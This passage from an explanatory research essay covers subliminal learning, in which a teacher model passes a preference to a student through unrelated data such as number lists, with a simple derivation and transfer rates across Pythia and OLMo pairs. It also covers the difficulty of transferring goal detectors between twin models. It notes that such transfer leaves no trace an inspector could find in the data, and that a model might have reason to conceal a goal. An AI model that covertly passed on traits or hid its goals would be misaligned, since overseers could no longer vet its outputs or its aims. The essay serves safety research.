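Siblings also respond alike to training, sometimes in ways that no reader of the training data would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model with a fondness for a particular animal can pass it on to a student model through data that never mentions the animal, such as lists of numbers (recounted in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). They called this subliminal learning, and it failed between models that had started from different initial weights.

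A simplified version of their theory shows why a common starting point helps. Let δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, it shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If a student starts from the same weights and trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

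ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student's weights cannot move away from the teacher's, and they move towards them whenever the teacher's outputs differ from the student's. A student with other weights has a different J, and the guarantee fails.

Transfer is still possible when the guarantee fails, and Tang and colleagues found it between small language models that had no common starting point and had not been post-trained. For each pair, they counted the runs in which the student ended up more likely to name the animal than every student in a control group. The last column gives the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

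| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest rates were well above chance. Subliminal learning through numbers therefore does not require shared ancestry, but shared ancestry makes it much stronger. Shared ancestry made no consistent difference when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Those probabilities can carry the preference directly because they cover animal names.

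The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, so the figures may not match ordinary practice. Tang and colleagues also found that the public Pythia models labelled as having different initial weights all started from the same weights, and they trained two replacements. Earlier studies that used those models to isolate the effect of initial weights need rechecking.

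In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a sibling's trait without reporting it, so the process doesn't make the sibling's goals readable. It does make a sibling harder to vouch for, because a model trained on a sibling's harmless-looking output could pick up that sibling's preference, and an inspector who searched the data for signs of the preference would find none. Szablewski and colleagues gave their students a different architecture from their teachers' to avoid this effect.

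### Carrying a goal detector to a twin

To read a twin network's goals, the reader first needs a map from one network's activations to the other's. The map captures only directions along which activations vary across the texts used to fit it, which is the coverage condition of Armstrong and colleagues. This may make goals hard to map. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a secret word moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones. If goals behave similarly, activations on ordinary text will vary little along the directions that represent them, and a map fitted on that text will miss those directions.

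The texts used to fit the map therefore have to bring out the goal-related state in both twins. A researcher who knows one twin's goal can choose texts that do so in that twin, but whether they also work in the other depends on whether it has the goal, which is what the researcher wants to find out. If the transferred detector finds nothing, the other twin may lack the goal, or the map may have failed to carry the detector over. Refusal was easier to transfer because every model in those experiments refused harmful requests, so a few such requests were enough to bring out the relevant state in both models.

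All of these tests also substitute planted behaviours for goals. A liking for Italian food is a fixed reaction to one subject, whereas a goal would influence choices across many subjects and might give a model a reason to conceal it. Emergent misalignment comes closest, since the broad misbehaviour was absent from the training data, but researchers still provoked it with harmful examples and knew what to look for. None of these studies involves reading a goal that a model acquired unprompted in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect.
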